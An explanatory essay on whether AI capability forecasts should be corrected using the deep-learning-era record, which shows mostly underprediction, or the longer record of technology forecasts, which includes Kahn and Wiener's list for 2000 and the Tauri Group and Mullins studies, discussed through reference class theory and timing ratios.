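# Should AI forecasts be corrected by the deep-learning record or by the longer record of technology forecasting?

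## What is a reference class, and how can it tell a forecaster which way to adjust?

Forecasts about AI usually give the year in which a system will manage some task or the score it will get on a test. A forecaster can check how earlier forecasts turned out and, if most of them missed in the same direction, adjust the new one to compensate. For an AI forecast, it is hard to know which way to adjust, because past forecasts about AI and past forecasts about technology in general appear to have missed in opposite directions.

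In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project revised its own forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The median is the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

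Suppose someone wants to correct the mid-2028 date. If they use forecasts about AI made since about 2012, when neural networks trained on large datasets became the main method, they will move the date earlier, because progress was mostly faster than forecast. If they use a century of forecasts about all kinds of technology, they will move it later, because those forecasts, people usually say, came true late or never. The two corrections differ only in the choice of past cases.

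A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a prediction. A *base rate* is how often, or by how much, something happened in that class. *Underprediction* means that progress came sooner or went further than forecast, and *overprediction* means that it came later or fell short. The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" don't distinguish these errors, because an optimist who promises a machine too early and a pessimist who fears it too early both overpredict.

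For forecasts of dates, the size of the error has a simple measure:

timing ratio = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

If someone expects a machine in ten years and it takes five, the ratio of actual to expected time is 0.5, an underprediction. If it takes fifteen, the ratio is 1.5, an overprediction. When the ratios in a reference class are mostly below 1, a forecaster has a reason to move a new forecast earlier, and when they are mostly above 1, a reason to move it later.

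The AI Futures Project already treats its own work this way. The same *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compares events with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimates that real progress has run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That is a timing ratio of about 1.5, which makes *AI 2027* an example of overprediction from the middle of the deep-learning era. By extending the observed pace forward, the group projects an Automated Coder in 2028.

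### Correcting a forecast by past cases

The standard account of the method is *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977; published as a paper in 1979). It separates what a forecaster knows about the case at hand (the plot of a novel, the plans for a building) from what the forecaster knows about similar cases (how novels sell, how long buildings take). People rely heavily on knowledge of the case at hand, even when they have little of it. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and bad weather doesn't delay the work. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at combining the chances by intuition. The remedy is to ask how long such projects usually take.

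Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a procedure, with a publisher as the example. The publisher chooses a class, say books of the same type, and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. Then he makes his own guess about the manuscript in front of him: 12,000. Next he has to say how well guesses like his predict sales. He reckons that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time, which converts to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Finally he pulls his guess toward the class average:

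corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (own guess − class average)

= 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

He should ignore the manuscript and answer 4,000 if the correlation is zero, and keep his 12,000 if it is perfect. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure, and they offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

They called this way of thinking the "external approach", but it is now known as the "outside view". Dan Lovallo recalls, in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, that he and Kahneman came up with that term and "inside view" in about 1993. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) blames over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, the habit of anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. Forecasters who take the outside view, by their definition, ignore the details of the case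 and use "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

Kahneman's favourite illustration of the outside view was a failure of his own. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, which expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a colleague about comparable teams, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Collins's *The outside view* reports that the team finished in eight years, a timing ratio of about 4. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of his colleague's estimate a fluke that should not count as evidence. He defended the outside view on general grounds, saying that it gives the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen".

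### Predicting an outcome and correcting an error

The publisher used his class to predict an outcome, the number of copies sold. A forecaster can also use a class of past forecasts to estimate the likely error in a new one and correct for it. This kind of class is easier to find. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, one new product may be so unlike another that comparing their development costs is pointless. The percentages by which those costs overran the budget can still be compared, because what makes planners realistic or unrealistic is much the same from one project to the next.

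Kahneman and Tversky's examples of problems with little or no relevant past data were long-range questions about technology: the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The arrival of an Automated Coder looks like another such problem, since there are no earlier Automated Coders whose arrival dates a forecaster could average. There are, however, many earlier forecasts with known results, and both the deep-learning record and the longer record consist of such forecasts. The two records differ in how wrong forecasters tend to be, and in which direction.

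Planners already correct errors this way. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford built a database of major projects, and according to Collins, decision makers used reference classes of such projects to adjust the cost estimates for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. Hardly anyone disputes that a rail line belongs in a class with other rail lines.

Correcting a forecast by the size of past errors works only if the new forecast was made in the same way as the old ones. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a student who planned to finish the last three homework assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky predicts 1 day early, based on past outcomes. Past errors give nearly the same answer: the plans slipped by 9,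 8 and 8 days, so the student should finish roughly on the deadline. But suppose the student has noticed the pattern and plans to finish only 2 days early. Past outcomes still give about 1 day early, but past errors now give 6 days late, which is absurd. Likewise, someone forecasting AI who has already moved the date to account for the record should not move it again.

### One case, many classes

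A forecaster predicting a book's sales could compare it with other books by its author, books on its topic, or hardback novels in general, and average sales may differ among these classes. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. The widest class has the most data but may group books that have little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to show the full range of sales the new book could have.

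Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as the frequency of an event in a long series, advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, points out that these two requirements conflict, since narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases and less reliable statistics. Salmon's own rule is to take the *broadest homogeneous* class. A class is homogeneous if there is no way to split it, without already knowing the outcomes, that changes the frequency of the outcome. Following the rule means splitting a class by every property that matters and no others, where a property C matters to outcome B within class A only if P(B given A and C) differs from P(B given A).

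Reichenbach's and Salmon's rules can give different answers. Suppose a life insurer wants the chance that a 60-year-old male smoker with blue eyes will live another ten years. Its files hold 20,000 male smokers of that age, 85% of whom lived that long. Of the 400 with blue eyes, 87% did. Four hundred cases make a fairly reliable statistic, so an insurer who follows Reichenbach strictly uses the narrower class and answers 87%. An insurer who follows Salmon answers 85%, because eye colour has nothing to do with survival and chance easily produces a two-point gap among 400 people. Smoking does affect survival, so an insurer who follows Salmon may not widen the class to all 60-year-old men.

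Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about whether "about AI, since 2012" is a relevant trait, like smoking, or an irrelevant one, like eye colour. If forecasters of AI err in the same way as forecasters of aircraft and medicines, separating the AI forecasts discards useful data and leaves the forecaster reading patterns into a small sample. If they err differently, pooling all the forecasts gives an average that fits neither group. Even if AI forecasts do differ in a way that matters, Reichenbach's condition also requires enough of them to show by how much.

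Salmon did not think his rule always gave an answer. He imagines drawing balls from an urn where a quarter of the prime-numbered draws are red and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Draw number two is both prime and even. No other draw is both, so there are no other draws of that kind to study, and one quarter and three quarters are equally good values for the chance of red on that draw.

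He did think the problem arose mainly for people who define probability by frequencies or by the tendencies of a physical set-up. The philosopher Alan Hájek disagreed in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). If probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, its value depends on which evidence one uses, and choosing the evidence raises the same problem as choosing a class. Someone for whom probability is only personal belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but such probabilities are no guide to what to believe. Adding a rule that ties belief to past frequencies brings the problem back. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. "Late, given that it is a forecast about technology" and "early, given that it is a forecast about AI" can then both be true of the same prediction, but this doesn't help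 a forecaster who needs one date.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman advises looking at several reference classes. If they agree, the answer is probably about right. If they disagree, as they plainly do for AI forecasts, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

### Choosing the class that suits

A forecaster who is free to choose the reference class can also choose the answer. Yudkowsky calls arguments over this choice "reference class tennis" and gives an example about self-improving AI. One commenter classed the idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose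 a class, he would pick the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects business as usual will look foolish. Whatever happens, one of the three can claim afterwards to have chosen the right class.

Yudkowsky accepts the homework prediction because the new assignment differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. He doubts that anything about advanced AI passes that test. Hanson answered in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum and that he had never tried to end the discussion. He proposed comparing the track records of the concepts each side relies on. They had argued the point five years earlier in a mailing-list thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). There, Hanson suggested collecting every prediction of an event that its forecaster had called unprecedented and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky replied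 that if no reference class is immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view.

Kokotajlo, whose forecast opened this discussion, would rather drop the phrase "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists what people had come to mean by it: extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds weird, and nudging an estimate to offset a suspected bias. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his "outside" list and his "inside" list. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and objects that the rest gain credibility from being associated with reference classes. His complaint about bias correction applies here. Someone who doubles a forecast time because they think things always take longer than people expect, or halves it because they think AI always surprises us, is using intuition to set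 the size of the correction. Without data on past errors, neither correction has the support that the research gives to reference classes.

Reviewers of the post thought a ban went too far. One wrote that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking what a speaker means would be enough. Another kept both terms, for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo found the milder version sensible but stood by his own. The milder version seems enough for the present question, because we can ask forecasters which class they mean and what the errors were.

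Forecasting tournaments offer a better answer to the charge of reference class tennis. In those run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly on geopolitical questions, nearly every question fits many classes, and forecasters choose among them by judgment. The best forecasters still do well, so the freedom to choose doesn't by itself prevent good forecasts. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Tournaments ask many questions, and most resolve soon, so forecasters who habitually choose badly find out. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) makes a related point about statistical prediction: making many predictions at once helps reduce the problem, but statistics alone cannot settle it for a single case. The date of the first Automated Coder is a single case, but the errors in earlier AI forecasts provide a larger set of cases.

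## How did forecasts of AI capabilities fare in the deep-learning era?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score anyone would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The first results came in a year later:

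| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths contest problems, with no answer options | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

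The forecasters had given ranges as well as single numbers, and the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the upper tail of their forecasts. This was partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range anyone could enter on some questions. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own numbers, estimated afterwards that the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no restriction on the ranges. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

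The forecast of 12.7% for the best MATH score in June 2022 was too low partly because of luck. Until the end of that month, the best score was still about 7%, roughly where it had been when the contest opened. Then a model called Minerva scored 50.3%, and its makers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the contest would have recorded 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts are harder to excuse. The forecasters expected the best score to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and it did so three years early.

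Forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again put MMLU far too low. Some forecasters had learned from the previous year's errors to expect more progress, and their remaining errors were small and in both directions.

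### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on the method. In each survey, the researchers estimate when AI will reach each milestone on a list, and the usual summary is the median answer.

The 2016 forecasts held up well at first. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reviewed the 32 milestones in 2023 and concluded that the 352 researchers surveyed had got progress "just right". By his count, six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six were late. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023 and a poker program to be good enough to win the World Series in 2019.

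Three years later, this verdict needs qualifying, because Alexander could test only the milestones predicted for the near future. In 2016 the researchers thought AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, about forty years ahead of that date. Meanwhile, several of the late milestones were games and physical tasks. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and neither had happened when Alexander wrote. So the balance of six and six came partly from combining errors in different kinds of task.

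Alexander also had doubts about the 2016 survey, in which Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways that mean nearly the same thing. The median answer was 2061 for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for automating every *occupation*. A change in wording wouldn't move a worked-out view by 77 years, so many respondents were probably making up an answer on the spot.

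The 2022 survey put the same questions to about 740 researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey went out. The poker program, for example, dated from 2019, but the researchers now expected it in 2027.

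That question may have been unfair, since people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about the past. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and according to Alexander's judges it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Much the same kind of expert forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suggests that respondents pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. The typical milestone's forecast date was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, although AI had improved a great deal in the six years between them. If a task sounds about six years off, a researcher will answer 2022 in the first survey and 2028 in the second. If AI first does the task in 2023, the first forecast is wrong by one year and the second by five, though both came from the same habit. I find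 no other explanation in the survey results that accounts for both rounds as simply.

On this account, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because "about six years" happened to be a fair guess for tasks of moderate difficulty at the time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release. This time researchers did update, and their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. If so, the typical researcher expected even less progress than the medians suggest, and the underprediction was worse.

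Some of the 2023 forecasts were still too late. The median date for AI writing simple Python code was 2025, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the real date at 2023 or 2024, and Alexander's judges had put it at 2021. The size of the error depends on how strictly someone judges whether a milestone has been met. A stricter judge will date the milestone later and so find a smaller error in these forecasts.

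The largest miss was in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. When Grace's team asked again in December 2024, after a year of rapid progress, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was later, at about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Todd reports. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the second survey, in which the median forecast was almost thirty years away.

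### The LEAP panel

Survey respondents who have never thought about a question before may not show how well careful forecasters can do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, a panel known as LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. They get a new set of questions each month and spend a median of 44 minutes on it. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

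In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, while the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by then. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Part of that jump may come from a change to the test. In June 2026 its makers released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If some of those errors were wrong reference answers, correcting them would have raised scores by itself. The revision can't explain everything, because the forecasts were already too low before it came out. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that level a year early.

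The panel did somewhat better on the Millennium Prize problems than the researchers in Grace's survey. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove the experts wrong. It counts against them mainly because it fits with their other misses.

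One of these concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the benchmark's hardest section. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the time the institute, which runs LEAP, wrote up the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

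A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had collectively solved. The forecast was still too low, but the score exaggerates the surprise because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

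In April 2026 the panel was asked to forecast the *time horizon*, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It expresses the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The published record had roughly doubled in less than three weeks, an increase the panel had expected to take more than eight months.

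Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

### Who was furthest off?

Todd ranks forecasters by their accuracy over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it.

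Experts and superforecasters probably differ little in their AI forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. For example, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and that superforecasters gave the lower forecasts.

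Todd traces some of his errors to uncertainty about which reference class to use. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than its long-run trend for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. This was a sensible compromise, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, so a comparable gain from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

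In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes making a similar adjustment and deciding sooner that it was too small. On 14 January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, meaning it succeeded at about half of tasks of that length. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, a level that steady exponential growth from 5 hours to 24 would not have reached until late July. In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

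Cotra's January forecast was for December, so it had not failed by March. The new measurement was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, too few to separate one strong model from another. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She changed her mind because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least some of the time, and because AI agents had meanwhile written a web browser and a C compiler. Her case is good evidence that a well-informed forecaster found progress surprisingly fast, but it doesn't show how large her error was.

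### Forecasters who expected too much

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took between six and 18 months. He calls these promises only a little too optimistic. The delay is small in months, but the results took one to three times as long as promised. At the same ratio, a ten-year promise could take 30 years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several bold forecasts as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions and had settled only five, so it provides examples of overprediction but no usable estimate of how often it occurs.

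The scenario *AI 2027* is a better test, because its creators included many numerical predictions and later graded them. The 65% pace mentioned earlier comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. The overall pace was 58% to 66% when they averaged by category and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested an overall pace of about 75%.

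The results for individual predictions varied widely around this average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 also overestimated scores on this benchmark, but according to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

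Forecasts of time horizons are the hardest to judge. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group published, which contained an error. The forecast was therefore accurate if we judge it by the model's path, but clearly too high if we judge it by the published curve.

*AI 2027* was likely to predict events too early even if its creators had no bias. Todd notes that it described the most likely single course of events (the mode), not the median. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail of late possibilities, because a technology can be decades late but can't arrive before today. The mode of such a distribution comes before the median, so events will take longer than the mode more than half the time. This may explain some of the gap between 65% and 100%.

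By the autumn of 2026 the same group had been surprised in the opposite direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model forecasts, published less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is right, *AI 2027* underestimated progress by late 2026 on this one measure, despite having overestimated progress for 2025.

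### How large were the errors?

The timing ratio puts these results on one scale. When a forecaster predicted AI's score for a given date, the ratio compares the time from the forecast to that date with the time from the forecast until AI reached that score.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021: over 50% on MATH | 45 months | 9 months | 0.2 |
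| Researchers, 2016: high-school essay | 7 years | 7 years | 1 |
| Researchers, 2016: publishable theorems | 50 years | 10 years at most | 0.2 or less |
| Researchers, 2022: five milestones met by ChatGPT | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Researchers, 2024: Millennium-type problem | about 29 years | under 2 years, if the solution holds | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | about 5 years | about 1 year at most | 0.2 or less |
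| LEAP experts, 2025: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | 5 years | weeks | about 0.02 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: all measured quantities | | | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Company leaders, by Todd's rule | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |

An average of this column would be misleading. The column over-represents forecasts that people wrote about because they failed. A thirty-year forecast can also be shown to be far too late within two years, but showing that it was too early takes thirty. Most of the very low ratios come from mathematics and programming, and many of them from the same burst of progress in 2025 and 2026, so they are not separate surprises.

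Even after a generous discount, the evidence shows that surveyed researchers, expert panels, superforecasters and the public have mostly underpredicted AI capabilities, often several-fold. The evidence is strongest for language, mathematics and coding benchmarks. It is weaker for tasks such as folding laundry, for which the 2016 researchers' forecasts were too early, and AI did worse than forecast on the robustness test in Steinhardt's contest. It is also weaker for people who had adjusted after seeing their recent forecasts fail, as Steinhardt did in 2022.

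Company leaders and *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than the researchers did, so correcting their dates by the researchers' errors would move those dates the wrong way if their own past errors persist. Kokotajlo belongs to this faster group, and his date of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder already accounts for the slow pace of 2025. The most relevant past forecasts for correcting his date are his own group's, which by November 2026 had missed once in each direction.

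## What does the long record of technology forecasting show?

Technology forecasters have a reputation for promising too much too soon. The usual examples are flying cars, fusion power and cities on the Moon. Those are all overpredictions, but a list of famous failures doesn't show how common they are. Several research groups have done better by collecting old forecasts in bulk and checking them. They usually emphasize the share that came true, and a low share looks like proof of overprediction.

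It isn't proof, because some of the failures may be forecasts of events that happened well before the predicted date. Someone correcting a new forecast most needs to know whether past forecasts were too early or too late, and researchers lose that information when they record only that a forecast failed.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) revisited the list after the deadline had passed.

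*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scoring. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 for things that hadn't happened but still might. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

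Every forecast on the list had the same deadline, so a forecast could fail only if the innovation had not appeared by 2000. Apart from disputes over vague wording, all the failures were therefore overpredictions. Albright's method could not detect underpredictions, because an innovation that appeared in 1975 counted as a success just like one that appeared in 1999. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and it came true well before the deadline.

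Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible expert who would call each innovation highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to happen, which would make them grossly overconfident. He cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of up to five to one, or about 83%, so they must have thought anything on the main list was likelier than that.

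Many AI forecasters, however, give a median date, and an event should happen by its median date only half the time. If Kahn and Wiener had meant the year 2000 as a median for each innovation, their 45% success rate would have been close to the expected 50% and would not justify moving a new median later. The rate is evidence of overprediction only because they claimed the innovations were much more likely than that.

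The success rate also varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication came true, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. A rate of 80% is still somewhat low for forecasts made with 90–95% confidence, but it would be far too high for median forecasts and would suggest that the dates were too late. Because AI runs on computers, computing is a natural reference class, wider than deep learning and narrower than technology as a whole.

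### Events that arrived, and events that never did

The US Department of Defense funded a much larger study, hiring the Tauri Group, a consultancy now called BryceTech, to find old technology forecasts and compare them with what happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

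An extended study followed in 2012. According to New Space Economy, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the analysts verified 1,055. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. In the first round, forecasts about computers and robots had been more accurate than those about other technologies, as in Albright's results.

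The finding that errors were evenly balanced is weaker evidence against the claim that forecasters overpredict than it seems, because researchers can calculate how early or late an event was only if it has happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) shows how much this matters. Muehlhauser's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned this follow-up from the same company. It covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000.

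Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time from the forecast to that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 forecasts about technology, 47 succeeded, or 37%. The other 81 include forecasts of events that came too early, too late or never, so the success rate doesn't show whether events tended to come earlier or later than forecast.

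To check whether forecasts tended to be early or late, Mullins subtracted the forecast year from the actual year, and concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. The entries in the timing table add up to 236 events with a date, out of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. If the table's averages are weighted by the number of events, the events happened about one year sooner than forecast. But the other 187 forecasts (44%) have no measured timing error, so this average leaves out any predicted events that never happened, which are the most extreme overpredictions.

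The forecasts that Mullins classed as expert judgment show the problem best. All but one came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Of the 58 expert forecasts in the analysis, only 10 succeeded. The 19 events that did happen came a median of six years earlier than the experts had said. The other 39 have no date. Someone who looked only at the dated events would conclude that the experts had been much too cautious, when the whole list would probably suggest that they had been too optimistic.

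Even some of the technologies counted as arriving earlier than forecast are doubtful cases. Gordon and Helmer forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts.

In the 2018 sample, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true, the lowest share for any method. This weakens an earlier finding by Fye and colleagues that expert forecasts produced the most events that eventually happened. They had inferred that experts are good at judging *whether* something will happen even if they are bad at judging when. But nearly all the expert forecasts in the 2018 sample came from one document by Gordon and Helmer, so the low share may reflect their choice of topics more than any general weakness of experts.

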